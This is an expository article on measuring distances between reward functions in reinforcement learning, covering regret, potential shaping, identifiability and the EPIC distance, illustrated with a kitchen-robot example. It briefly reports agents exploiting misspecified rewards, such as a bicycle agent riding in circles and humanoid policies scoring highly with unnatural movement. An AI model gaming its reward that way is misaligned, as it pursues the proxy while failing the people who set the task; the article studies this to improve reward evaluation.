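# Distances between reward functions and what they imply for partial alignment

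## Reward functions, policies and regret

A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen in an environment, with higher numbers for better events. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, uses a reward function to define the task, and training adjusts the system's behaviour so that it collects more reward. A reward function can also represent what a person values, or what an AI system in effect pursues. This gives a mathematical form to two questions about AI alignment: how close an AI's values need to be to human values, and how to measure that closeness.

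For most real tasks nobody can write down the right reward function, so engineers infer one from demonstrations or from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, and the result is seldom exactly right. Measuring the error requires a distance between reward functions. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed one called EPIC, which they describe as the first method to evaluate reward functions quantitatively without training anything on them. Other researchers have since proposed alternatives, and all of these distances build on the same few concepts from the theory of sequential decisions.

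### States, actions and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states the environment can be in, a set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The model also has a distribution over starting states and a reward function R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to each transition from state s to state s′ by action a. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

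For example, suppose a robot vacuum works in a kitchen whose floor is either dirty or clean. The floor starts out dirty. Each hour the robot either sweeps, which leaves the floor clean, or rests, which leaves it dirty. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts for 0.9 of its value after one hour and 0.81 after two. The true reward is the value of each hour to the owner, which is 2 for sweeping (3 for the clean floor minus 1 for the noise) and 0 for resting.

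A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a policy π, written J(π), is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects. Always sweeping has a return of 2 + 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 20. Never sweeping has a return of 0, and every other policy has a return between 0 and 20.

The manufacturer cannot measure the owner's satisfaction, so it gives the robot a reward of 1 for each hour spent sweeping a dirty floor and 0 for any other hour. This is a proxy reward, which the robot optimises in place of the true one. The best policy under the proxy is to sweep, rest until the floor is dirty again, and repeat. Under the owner's reward, this policy returns about 10.5, which is 9.5 less than the best policy for that reward. This difference is the regret.

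Regret is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the unit of reward. It would be a hundred times larger here if the owner had counted in cents instead of dollars. Normalised regret is regret divided by the difference between the best and worst possible true returns. In this example it is 9.5 out of 20, or 0.47, on a scale from 0 (the best possible return) to 1 (the worst).

The loss is divided by that gap, rather than by the overall size of the rewards, because *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) argues that what matters is the reward lost relative to the reward that was available. In the kitchen example, suppose the owner adds 1,000 to every hour's reward, whatever the robot does. Always sweeping now returns 10,020 and the dust policy about 10,010, so the loss is only about 0.1% of the best return. But every policy receives the extra 10,000, and the dust policy still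 loses nearly half of the reward that depends on what the robot does.

### Behaviour as a vector of frequencies

Instead of adding up rewards hour by hour, one can count how often each transition occurs, discounting the later occurrences, and multiply each count by its reward. The list of discounted frequencies is the policy's occupancy measure:

η^π(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a, Sₜ₊₁ = s′)

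If the frequencies and the rewards are both written as vectors, the return is their dot product, J(π) = η^π · R. In the kitchen, there are eight conceivable transitions (two states × two actions × two next states), but only four can happen.

| | Sweep dirty floor | Rest, floor dirty | Sweep clean floor | Rest, floor clean | True return | Dust return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sweep | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
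| Sweep only when dirty | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 10.5 | 5.26 |
| Never sweep | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *True reward* | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | | |
| *Dust reward* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |

This form is useful because it separates the environment's dynamics, which enter only through the frequencies, from preferences, which enter only through the reward vector.

Not every list of frequencies is achievable. For example, the robot cannot sweep a dirty floor more often than the floor gets dirty. The discounted time spent in a state must equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the discounted flow into it. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls this the flow-conservation constraint, and notes that every occupancy measure corresponds to a feasible policy. Since the constraints are linear, the achievable vectors form a polytope, the many-dimensional version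 of a polygon. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which pick one fixed action in each state. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the polytope's dimension as |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.

For the kitchen that comes to 2, so the polytope is a triangle with the three policies in the table as its corners. (A fourth deterministic policy, resting when the floor is dirty and sweeping when it is clean, never reaches a clean floor, so its frequencies are the same as those of never sweeping.) A policy that tosses a coin each hour lies inside the triangle. A reward function defines a direction, and finding the best policy means going as far in that direction as the polytope allows, which is a linear programming problem. The best policy for the owner's reward is at one corner of the triangle,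 and the best for the dust reward is at another.

The problem is simpler if the agent chooses only once. A utility function over N options is a vector of N numbers, a policy is a vector of N probabilities, and expected utility is their dot product. Someone who values tea at 3, coffee at 2 and water at 0 gets an expected utility of 1.5 from a fair coin toss between tea and water. Every probability vector is available, so the polytope has one corner for each option and N − 1 dimensions. One can treat a sequential problem the same way, with whole histories as the options, but Skalse and colleagues caution that the match is inexact because no policy can produce some of the probability distributions over histories.

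### Why raw distance misleads

The straight-line (L2) distance between two reward vectors is the square root of their summed squared differences. Skalse and colleagues point out that this distance can be large even when the two rewards rank policies the same way, and small even when they rank them differently.

The raw distance between two reward vectors is a poor guide to whether they rank policies alike. Multiplying the owner's reward (2, 0, 2, 0) by 100 gives (200, 0, 200, 0), which is about 280 away but ranks every policy identically. Dividing it by 100 gives a vector with entries of 0.02, which is less than 0.06 from its own negative, yet the best policy under one is the worst under the other. In general, εR and −εR get arbitrarily close as ε shrinks, but they still rank policies in opposite orders unless R gives every policy the same return. The dust reward, which loses the owner nearly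 half her possible return, is only 2.2 from the true reward, and so by raw distance is a much closer match than the hundredfold reward.

Rescaling both vectors to the same length resolves these examples, but it does not remove other differences between rewards that leave the ranking of all policies unchanged.

### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

Most researchers have instead trained a policy on the learned reward and examined its behavior, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. This takes a lot of computation, and it can make a good reward look bad if the training goes badly.

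In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model trains on a reward model fitted to people's preferences. Developers usually grade reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that the reward model ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that accuracy does not guarantee progress. Training slows down if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the language model currently tends to produce. The minimum time for a fixed improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in those scores. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to train on, and can improve the language model more slowly than a much less accurate one. The proof of that comparison assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every output, but experiments on models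 of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

The strength of the learning algorithm also affects whether differences between rewards show up in the trained policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write reward functions for simulated robots and revise them after seeing the results. It deliberately uses a modest learning algorithm on some of the tasks, because a stronger one would have solved several of them under almost any reasonable reward and hidden the differences. The paper also uses EPIC to measure how far each reward is from the benchmark's own reward. That distance had almost no relation to the trained policy's score (rank correlations of −0.08 and +0.08 on two sets of tasks), so the two measure different things, and the result could count against the distance as a predictor as much as against the score.

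A high score can be misleading. In the same study, 9 of 67 learned policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged the movement unnatural in all nine. There were only two raters, both authors, but hand-scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place also earned comparable reward, and that result did not depend on the raters' judgment.

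The more serious problem with the rollout method is that it cannot detect errors in comparisons the agent has not had to make. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three states that an agent can reach. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned a reward that ranks A above C and C above B. As long as A is available, the agent goes there, so its behaviour looks flawless and its regret is zero. If A becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the worse of the two remaining states, and normalised regret jumps from 0 to 1 even though the learned reward has not changed.

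Two rewards that favor the same policy in one environment can favor different policies in another, even when no option is missing. Gleave and colleagues also describe two rewards on a small grid, one of which puts a steep penalty on the cells along a cliff. Both rewards have the same best route when every move goes as intended. If the floor is slippery, the best routes differ, because under the cliff reward it is better to accept a small penalty and walk well away from the edge.

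Learned rewards show the same pattern. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell examined a reward learned in simple grid environments. Its values differed substantially from those of the true reward, but policies trained on the two earned almost identical returns. The researchers also described a changed environment in which the learned reward would lead to a true return of zero, but they did not test this.

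A learned reward can fail to train a good new policy even when the environment stays the same. Gleave and colleagues tried a technique that infers a reward from expert demonstrations while training a policy alongside it. In a maze task, the policy trained alongside the reward scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. A new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward in the same maze scored −27.3. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a similar problem with rewards learned from preference comparisons. In a simulated running task, giving the original policy more training during reward learning improved that policy but worsened new policies trained from scratch on the frozen reward. They suggest that a skilled policy supplies examples of mostly good behaviour, so the reward model learns little about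 the poor behaviour that every new policy starts with. They did not see a significant effect of this kind in their small grid environments, so it may not be general.

Checking the learned reward against held-out examples does not solve this problem. It only shows that the reward is right on similar examples, and optimisation then moves the agent's behaviour away from such examples.

### What kind of distance to ask for

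Comparing reward functions directly avoids training a policy, but it requires a true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues concede that one is rarely available outside benchmarks. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers distances particularly suitable when a true reward is available, because they need no policy learning.

A function d is a metric if it meets four conditions. The distance from anything to itself is zero. Distance is symmetric, so d(x, y) = d(y, x). The triangle inequality holds, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Two different objects are never at distance zero. A pseudometric must meet only the first three conditions. The fourth is undesirable for reward functions because R and 100R express the same preferences, but a metric would have to put some distance between them because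 they are different functions.

The triangle inequality is also useful when consulting the true reward takes a lot of work because it means asking people. Researchers can do that work once to build a stand-in within ε of the true reward, then compare every later candidate with the stand-in. A candidate's distance from the true reward exceeds its distance from the stand-in by at most ε.

Symmetry is harder to reconcile with regret, because regret depends on which reward function is used to judge the policy. In the kitchen example, the dust policy loses 0.47 of the possible range under the owner's reward, while always sweeping loses 0.81 under the dust reward. A symmetric distance cannot equal both figures, so it can at most bound regret, with a small distance ruling out a large loss.

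Being a pseudometric is a weak requirement, because even a function that assigns distance zero to every pair of rewards satisfies it, and that function is useless. The main task in designing a distance is to decide which pairs should be at distance zero.

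## When two reward functions express the same preferences

Two reward functions that express the same preferences should be at distance zero. Positive scaling, such as counting in cents instead of dollars, does not change the preferences. Two other kinds of change also preserve the ranking of policies, but they can alter the numbers so much that the two reward functions look unrelated or even opposed.

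### Potential shaping

An agent that earns a reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, can backfire. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

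*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) works through a smaller version in which every step has a reward of −1 and a step forward adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together total 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that does not discount does better by going back and forth forever than by finishing. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this, because the round trip then totals −2, as it did before the bonus.

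Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form of this remedy. Assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s′. Over a whole history s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as do γ²Φ(s₂) and the later intermediate terms. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. Since γ is less than 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). No policy can influence the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

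In the kitchen example, let the potential be 20 when the floor is dirty and 0 when it is clean, with γ = 0.9. Sweeping a dirty floor now earns 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −18, and resting while it stays dirty earns 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2. Sweeping a clean floor still earns 2, and letting a clean floor get dirty earns 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18. This new reward ranks the policies exactly as the owner does, even though it looks like the reward of someone who wants a dirty kitchen.

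| | Owner's reward, γ = 0.9 | Shaped reward, γ = 0.9 | Owner's reward, γ = 0.5 | Shaped reward, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sweep | 20 | 0 | 4 | −16 |
| Sweep only when dirty | 10.5 | −9.5 | 2.7 | −12 |
| Never sweep | 0 | −20 | 0 | −4 |

With γ = 0.9, shaping lowers each return by 20, because the floor starts out dirty and Φ(dirty) = 20. The last two columns use the same two rewards with γ = 0.5. The potential terms no longer cancel, and the shaped reward ranks the three policies in the opposite order to the owner's reward. Shaping is therefore safe only with the discount factor used to construct it.

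*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out further conditions for the cancellation. The potential must be bounded, or the leftover term might not vanish. If the task can end, the potential is usually set to zero in every final state. Otherwise the agent keeps γᵀΦ(s_T) when it stops, and it can gain by choosing where and when to stop.

Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping. The extra 1,000 an hour in the earlier example corresponds to a potential of −10,000 in both states, since 0.9 × (−10,000) + 10,000 = 1,000.

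Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As Gleave and colleagues put it, if an addition is not potential shaping, then for some reward and some transition function, no policy is optimal both before and after the addition. Someone who knows nothing about the environment or the original reward can therefore safely add only potential shaping.

Shaping can still affect how quickly an agent learns. Klassen notes that if the potential of each state equals the best return available from it, the best return under the shaped reward is zero from every state, which would make learning easy. A distance that ignores shaping compares only the preferences that two rewards express, so it does not measure whether an agent would learn faster from one than from the other.

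### S′-redistribution

A reward function can assign different numbers to different outcomes of the same action, but the agent chooses only the action. Suppose the robot succeeds in cleaning a dirty floor 80% of the time it sweeps. The owner's reward function gives 2 for the attempt, whatever the result. Another gives 10 if the floor comes clean and −30 if it does not. The expected reward for sweeping under the second function is also 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so every policy has the same expected return under both.

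Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, named this change S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the random next state. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by S′-redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

where the environment's transition function gives the probabilities of S′. The definition also allows any change at all to the rewards of impossible transitions, since these have probability zero. With a perfect brush, for example, the reward for sweeping a dirty floor and leaving it dirty could be a million without affecting anything.

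### The policy-ordering theorem

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

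Each reward's return is a linear function on the polytope of occupancy measures. If two linear functions rank all points of the polytope the same way, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So if R₁ and R₂ rank all policies the same way, some positive multiple of R₁ differs from R₂ by a reward D that gives every policy the same return.

It remains to find out what D can look like. No action can be better than another under D, because then some policies would do better than others. Each state s therefore has a single value V(s), whatever the agent does next, and every action a must satisfy

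E[D(s, a, S′)] + γE[V(S′)] = V(s)

Rearranging this gives an expected value for D of γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s), where Φ = −V. So D is potential shaping plus S′-redistribution, which accounts for the differences between outcomes that average out.

Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, has a similar result. Two utility functions express the same preferences over lotteries if and only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Other changes can preserve the order of the options but not the order of the lotteries. With utilities of 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 0 for water, a person prefers coffee to a coin toss between tea and water, which is worth 1.5. Squaring the utilities gives 9, 4 and 0. The order of the drinks is unchanged, but the person now prefers the toss, which is worth 4.5, to coffee.

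The two results do not match exactly if the lotteries are over whole histories. Skalse and colleagues proved that preferences over such lotteries determine the reward up to positive scaling, shaping with a potential that is equal across all starting states, and changes to transitions that can never occur. These preferences leave less freedom in the reward than the policy ordering does. Someone comparing histories can tell whether a successful sweep is worth more than a failed one, or a clean starting floor more than a dirty one. The ranking of policies does not depend on these judgments, because a policy controls neither whether a sweep succeeds nor how the floor starts.

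### How many numbers matter

A reward function has |S| × |A| × |S| entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state. We can use the theorem to count how many independent directions in the space of reward functions affect the policy ordering.

For each state and action there are |S| entries, one per next state, and only their expected value matters. S′-redistribution therefore removes |S| − 1 dimensions for each of the |S||A| pairs and leaves |S||A| expected rewards. Shaping removes another |S| dimensions, one for each state's potential. None of these overlaps with what redistribution has already removed. An overlap would require a nonzero potential with γE[Φ(S′)] = Φ(s) for every state and action, which is impossible because the left side is always smaller in size than the largest potential. In total,

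|S|²|A| − |S||A|(|S| − 1) − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1)

This is also the dimension of the polytope of occupancy measures, because a reward can affect the ranking only along directions in which policies differ. Positive scaling does not reduce this dimension, but it makes the length of the remaining vector irrelevant, so only the vector's direction determines preferences.

An environment with 32 states and 4 actions has 4,096 reward entries. Redistribution reduces these to 128 expected rewards, and shaping reduces the 128 to 96 dimensions. The other 4,000 dimensions don't affect the ranking of policies.

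In the kitchen with the perfect brush, the reward's eight entries reduce to four and then to two. We can get these two numbers by choosing the potential so that resting earns 0 in both states, then reading off the rewards for sweeping a dirty floor and a clean one. The owner's reward and the shaped reward that seemed to favour dirt both become (2, 2). The dust reward becomes (1, 0), which points in a different direction.

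### Three standards of sameness

Ordering policies the same way is one of three standards researchers use for calling two rewards the same. A weaker one requires only that they have the same optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that this allows any change that keeps the best actions in each state best, even if it reorders the rest. For example, always sweeping is the best policy under both the owner's reward and a reward of −1 for sweeping a dirty floor, 2 for sweeping a clean floor and 0 for resting. But the second reward gives always sweeping a return of 17, sweeping only when dirty −5.3 and never sweeping 0, so it ranks the last two policies in the opposite order from the owner's reward.

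The ordering of policies matters if the best policy becomes unavailable, as in the earlier example with states A, B and C. If the robot may sweep at most every other hour, the best policy under the altered reward is never to sweep, which is worth nothing to the owner. The ordering also matters when nothing in the environment changes, because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, as Skalse and colleagues note, and the reward then has to rank the policies they do find.

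The strictest standard requires two reward functions to order policies the same way under every possible transition function. Scaling meets this standard, and so does potential shaping, because the shaping terms telescope along every history, however likely it is. S′-redistribution does not, because it depends on the transition probabilities.

With the old brush, the two rewards agreed about every policy. Suppose the brush wears out and now cleans a dirty floor only half the time. The owner's reward for an attempt is still 2, but the reward that gives 10 for success and −30 for failure now has an expected value of −10. The best possible future after success has a value of 20, which adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 9 to the value of trying, too little to offset the expected loss of 10. Under this reward, the robot does best by never sweeping, which is the worst policy for the owner.

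Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any reward and any two transition functions, one can redistribute the reward so that it stays equivalent to the original under the first transition function but has any chosen expected values under the second, at every state and action where the two functions differ. So if redistribution is undetectable in data from one environment, those data guarantee nothing about those states and actions in another.

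The theorem concerns the worst case, and a small change in the environment does much damage only if the rewards are extreme. If the brush's success rate falls from 80% to 79%, the expected reward falls by a hundredth of the difference between the rewards for success and failure. For it to fall by 12, as in the example, that difference would have to be 1,200 instead of 40. Skalse and Abate likewise expect similar environments to give similar orderings, but they did not analyse this case.

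The problem remains even if rewards depend only on the state and action, which leaves nothing to redistribute. Skalse and Abate point out that in this setting one can still add γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s) without changing the policy ordering. The expectation depends on the transition function, so an addition that preserves the ordering in one environment may change it in another.

Skalse and Abate found two rewards that rank policies the same way under every transition function, even though scaling and shaping cannot turn one into the other. One reward gives 1 if a particular action in state s₁ leaves the agent there and 0.5 if it moves the agent to s₂. The other swaps these two numbers, and both rewards are zero everywhere else. Whatever the transition probabilities, the expected rewards for that action are both positive or both zero, and nothing else earns anything, so the ranking is always the same.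 This does not contradict the converse proved by Ng and colleagues, which guarantees only that a non-shaping addition changes the optimal policies for some original reward.

The standard for "same preferences" determines what a distance should ignore. If the environment is known and fixed, a distance can ignore S′-redistribution, since it doesn't affect the ranking of policies. If the environment may change, two rewards that differ by S′-redistribution may come to rank policies differently, so it is safer to count the difference. For this reason, EPIC ignores only scaling and shaping, while the STARC distances also ignore redistribution.

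A cautious distance, which ignores only scaling and shaping, can place two rewards far apart even though they rank all currently available policies the same way. With 32 states and 4 actions, it compares rewards in 4,096 − 32 = 4,064 dimensions, but only 96 of these affect the ranking in any one environment.

### What data can never settle

When a system learns a reward from people, some features of the reward may remain undetermined even with unlimited data, because several rewards predict the same observations. Researchers call this partial identifiability. It is harmless if all the remaining candidates rank policies in the same order and the environment stays the same.

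Demonstrations by a perfect expert are consistent with many reward functions. Anyone who watches a robot sweep every hour cannot tell whether its reward is the owner's or the altered one that penalises sweeping a dirty floor, because both have the same best actions and a perfect expert takes only those.

A demonstrator who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who always chooses the best action. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage (its long-run value minus that of the best action) and β measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. On a clean floor, resting has an advantage of −2 under the owner's reward and −4.7 under the altered one. With β = 1, the demonstrator rests in about 12% of the hours that begin with a clean floor under the owner's reward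 and about 1% under the altered one, so with enough demonstrations one can tell the rewards apart.

Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward function. All results in the table assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce the data.

| Data | What remains undetermined | Is the policy ordering settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | At least any change that keeps the best actions best | No |
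| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations, β known | Shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; rewards of transitions that never occur | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of histories | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least scale and the rewards of impossible transitions, and in some environments much more | Not always |

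The noisy comparisons in the table follow a similar model, in which people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. The frequency of mistakes then shows how much better one option is than another. Error-free comparisons show only which option is better, so they may not distinguish utilities of 3, 2 and 0 from 9, 4 and 0. When outcomes depend on chance, knowing only this ranking can be too little even to find the best policy.

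Comparisons between fragments of histories narrow down the reward function more than comparisons between whole histories, because a fragment can be a single transition. Shaping changes the rewards of individual transitions, and these changes cancel only over a complete history.

Noisy data has this advantage only if the noise has the assumed form. Skalse and Abate showed that a learner who assumes Boltzmann rationality is still guaranteed to recover the policy ordering if β is wrong, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. People do not follow the model exactly, so their rewards are harder to learn than the table suggests.

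Combining several kinds of data helps identify the reward function only if they leave different things about it undetermined. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds leave similar things undetermined in a fixed environment. Data from several environments are more promising, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) with showing that such data can reduce the ambiguity.

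In the kitchen example, let x be the reward for a successful sweep of a dirty floor and y the reward for a failed one. Ignoring shaping, Boltzmann-rational demonstrations with the 80% brush establish that 0.8x + 0.2y = 2, which many pairs satisfy, including x = 10 and y = −30. Demonstrations with the worn brush also establish that 0.5x + 0.5y = 2, and the only solution to both equations is x = y = 2. Shaping remains undetermined even with both brushes, because it never affects what the demonstrator does.

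## The EPIC distance

EPIC, which stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is unaffected by positive scaling and potential shaping but not by S′-redistribution. To compute it, Gleave and colleagues first replace each reward with a standard version that shaping cannot change. They then measure the correlation between the two standard versions, which does not depend on their scale.

### Removing the shaping

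Every reward function has infinitely many shaped versions, one for each choice of potential. Canonicalisation picks one of them to stand for all the others, and EPIC does this by averaging over random transitions. The user chooses a distribution over states and another over actions, for example uniform ones. These supply two independent random states, S and S′, and a random action A. The canonical reward is

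C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Suppose someone adds 1 to the potential of s. Shaping then lowers the reward for every transition out of s by 1, so R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) both fall by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. Adding 1 to the potential of s′ raises R(s, a, s′) by γ and lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by 1. The formula adds γ times that average, so this change cancels too.

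The averages also include the mean potential of the random next state S′. The last term, γR(S, A, S′), removes it because S and S′ have the same distribution. This term also cancels any constant added to the reward. Adding 1,000 to every reward changes the four terms by 1,000, 1,000γ, −1,000 and −1,000γ, which sum to zero.

Take an environment with two states, x and y, rewards that ignore the action, uniform distributions and γ = 0.5. Let R be 1 for moving from x to y and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.5 for leaving x, 0 for leaving y and 0.25 overall. The canonical reward for moving from x to y is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The table shows the other canonical values for R. It also shows the values for a version of R shaped with a potential of 10 at y and 0 at x, and for a reward function that gives 1 for moving from y to x.

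| Transition | R | R after shaping | Canonical form of both | Reward for y→x | Its canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x→x | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.125 |
| x→y | 1 | 6 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 |
| y→x | 0 | −10 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.375 |
| y→y | 0 | −5 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.375 |

### Measuring what remains

The second step compares the canonical rewards over a coverage distribution, which gives each transition a weight in the comparison. EPIC takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two sets of values. This is 1 if one set is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one is a negative multiple of the other plus a constant. The Pearson distance turns the correlation into a number between 0 and 1:

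D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

In the example, the canonical rewards for x→y and y→x have a correlation of 0.6, so their distance is √0.2, or 0.447. The raw rewards have a correlation of −1/3 because they reward different moves. But an agent cannot move from x to y twice without returning to x in between, so both rewards encourage going back and forth. They differ mainly in which move should come first, and this matters less when the agent discounts the future less. With γ = 0.9, the distance falls to 0.10.

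If we treat the two canonical rewards as vectors and rescale each to length 1, the Pearson distance D is half the straight-line distance between their tips. If the angle between the vectors is θ, then ρ = cos θ and D = sin(θ/2). The two rewards in the example are 53° apart. Rewards at right angles have a distance of 0.71, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

The square root is needed for the triangle inequality. For three vectors in a plane at 0°, 45° and 90°, 1 − ρ is 0.29 between neighbouring vectors and 1 between the outer two. The two smaller distances sum to less than 1, which violates the inequality. The corresponding Pearson distances are 0.38 and 0.71, which satisfy it.

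Skalse and colleagues proved the geometric interpretation and clarified a condition that Gleave and colleagues had left ambiguous. The coverage distribution has to match the distributions used for canonicalisation. Otherwise the canonical rewards may not average zero, and then the correlation is not the cosine of the angle between them. Many experiments with EPIC don't meet this condition because they take the coverage distribution from recorded behaviour, in which the next state depends on the current one, whereas canonicalisation draws the two states independently.

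With γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions over all eight conceivable transitions in the kitchen, the EPIC distance between the dust reward and the owner's reward is 0.45. The shaped reward that seemed to favour dirt and the owner's reward multiplied by 100 are both at distance zero from the owner's reward.

### The regret bound

Suppose an agent optimises R_B when the true reward is R_A, and let D be the EPIC distance between them. Gleave and colleagues proved that the best policy for R_B loses at most

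16K‖R_A‖₂D / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy for R_A, measured by R_A. Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true rewards under the coverage distribution.

The constant K depends on how well the coverage distribution represents the two optimal policies. For each transition, K times its coverage probability must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time step. If either policy is certain to make a transition at some step, and that transition's coverage probability is 1/1,000, then K must be at least 1,000. If the transition's coverage probability is zero, no value of K is large enough and the theorem gives no bound. A uniform coverage distribution always satisfies the condition, but K can then be as large as |S|²|A|, the number of conceivable transitions.

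The 16 in the bound comes from multiplying 2, 2 and 4:

- If two rewards differ by δ on average under the coverage distribution, either policy's returns under them differ by at most Kδ/(1 − γ). Regret can be twice this, because R_B may overrate its own best policy and underrate the truly best one.
- Once the canonical rewards have length 1, δ is at most 2D, because D is half the distance between them.
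- Converting back to the original units multiplies the loss by the length of the canonical reward. This is at most 4‖R_A‖₂, because canonicalisation combines four terms, none of them larger than R_A in root-mean-square size.

The bound is very loose. For the kitchen with a perfect brush, K is 8, ‖R_A‖₂ is 1.41 and D is 0.449, so the bound is about 813. The dust policy loses 9.5, and no policy can lose more than 20. D would have to be below about 0.011 for the bound to fall below 20 and rule out the worst policy.

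In larger environments, the bound is informative only at far smaller distances. If every reward is either 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so D must be below 1/(8K). With 32 states, 4 actions and K at its maximum for uniform coverage, this limit is about 0.00003. Leaving implausible transitions out of the coverage distribution reduces K, but this requires some knowledge of which transitions the policies will make. In practice, the theorem mainly guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does. Gleave and colleagues extended this guarantee to continuous environments, assuming that rewards change smoothly.

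The original bound covers only optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues proved a version for any two policies, so it also applies to an agent that has not finished learning. If R_B ranks one policy at least as high as a second, switching from the second to the first lowers the return under R_A by at most a constant times ‖R_A‖₂D. The constant does not depend on the transition function.

EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, so a large distance does not imply a large regret. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance measure could imply this in every environment. For example, if every action sends the agent to a random state and the reward depends only on the states, all policies earn the same return and regret is zero for any pair of rewards.

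### Tests against two other distances

Gleave and colleagues built two distances to compare with EPIC because there were no established ones. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the total rewards that two reward functions give to the same episodes, sampled by running a policy many times. ERC is simple, but shaping shifts an episode's total by the potential of its starting state, so if episodes start in different states, suitable shaping can give the distance almost any value.

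Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) finds the smallest distance between any scaled and shaped version of one reward and a second reward. It then divides this by the distance it would get if the first reward were zero everywhere. NPEC is not always symmetric, and outside small environments, computing it requires a numerical search that may stop before finding the closest version.

The first test used a simulated point that accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the centre. Some of the hand-written rewards were shaped versions of others, so their true distance was zero. EPIC put these pairs less than 0.001 apart. For one such pair, NPEC gave a distance of 0.58 and ERC gave 0.56.

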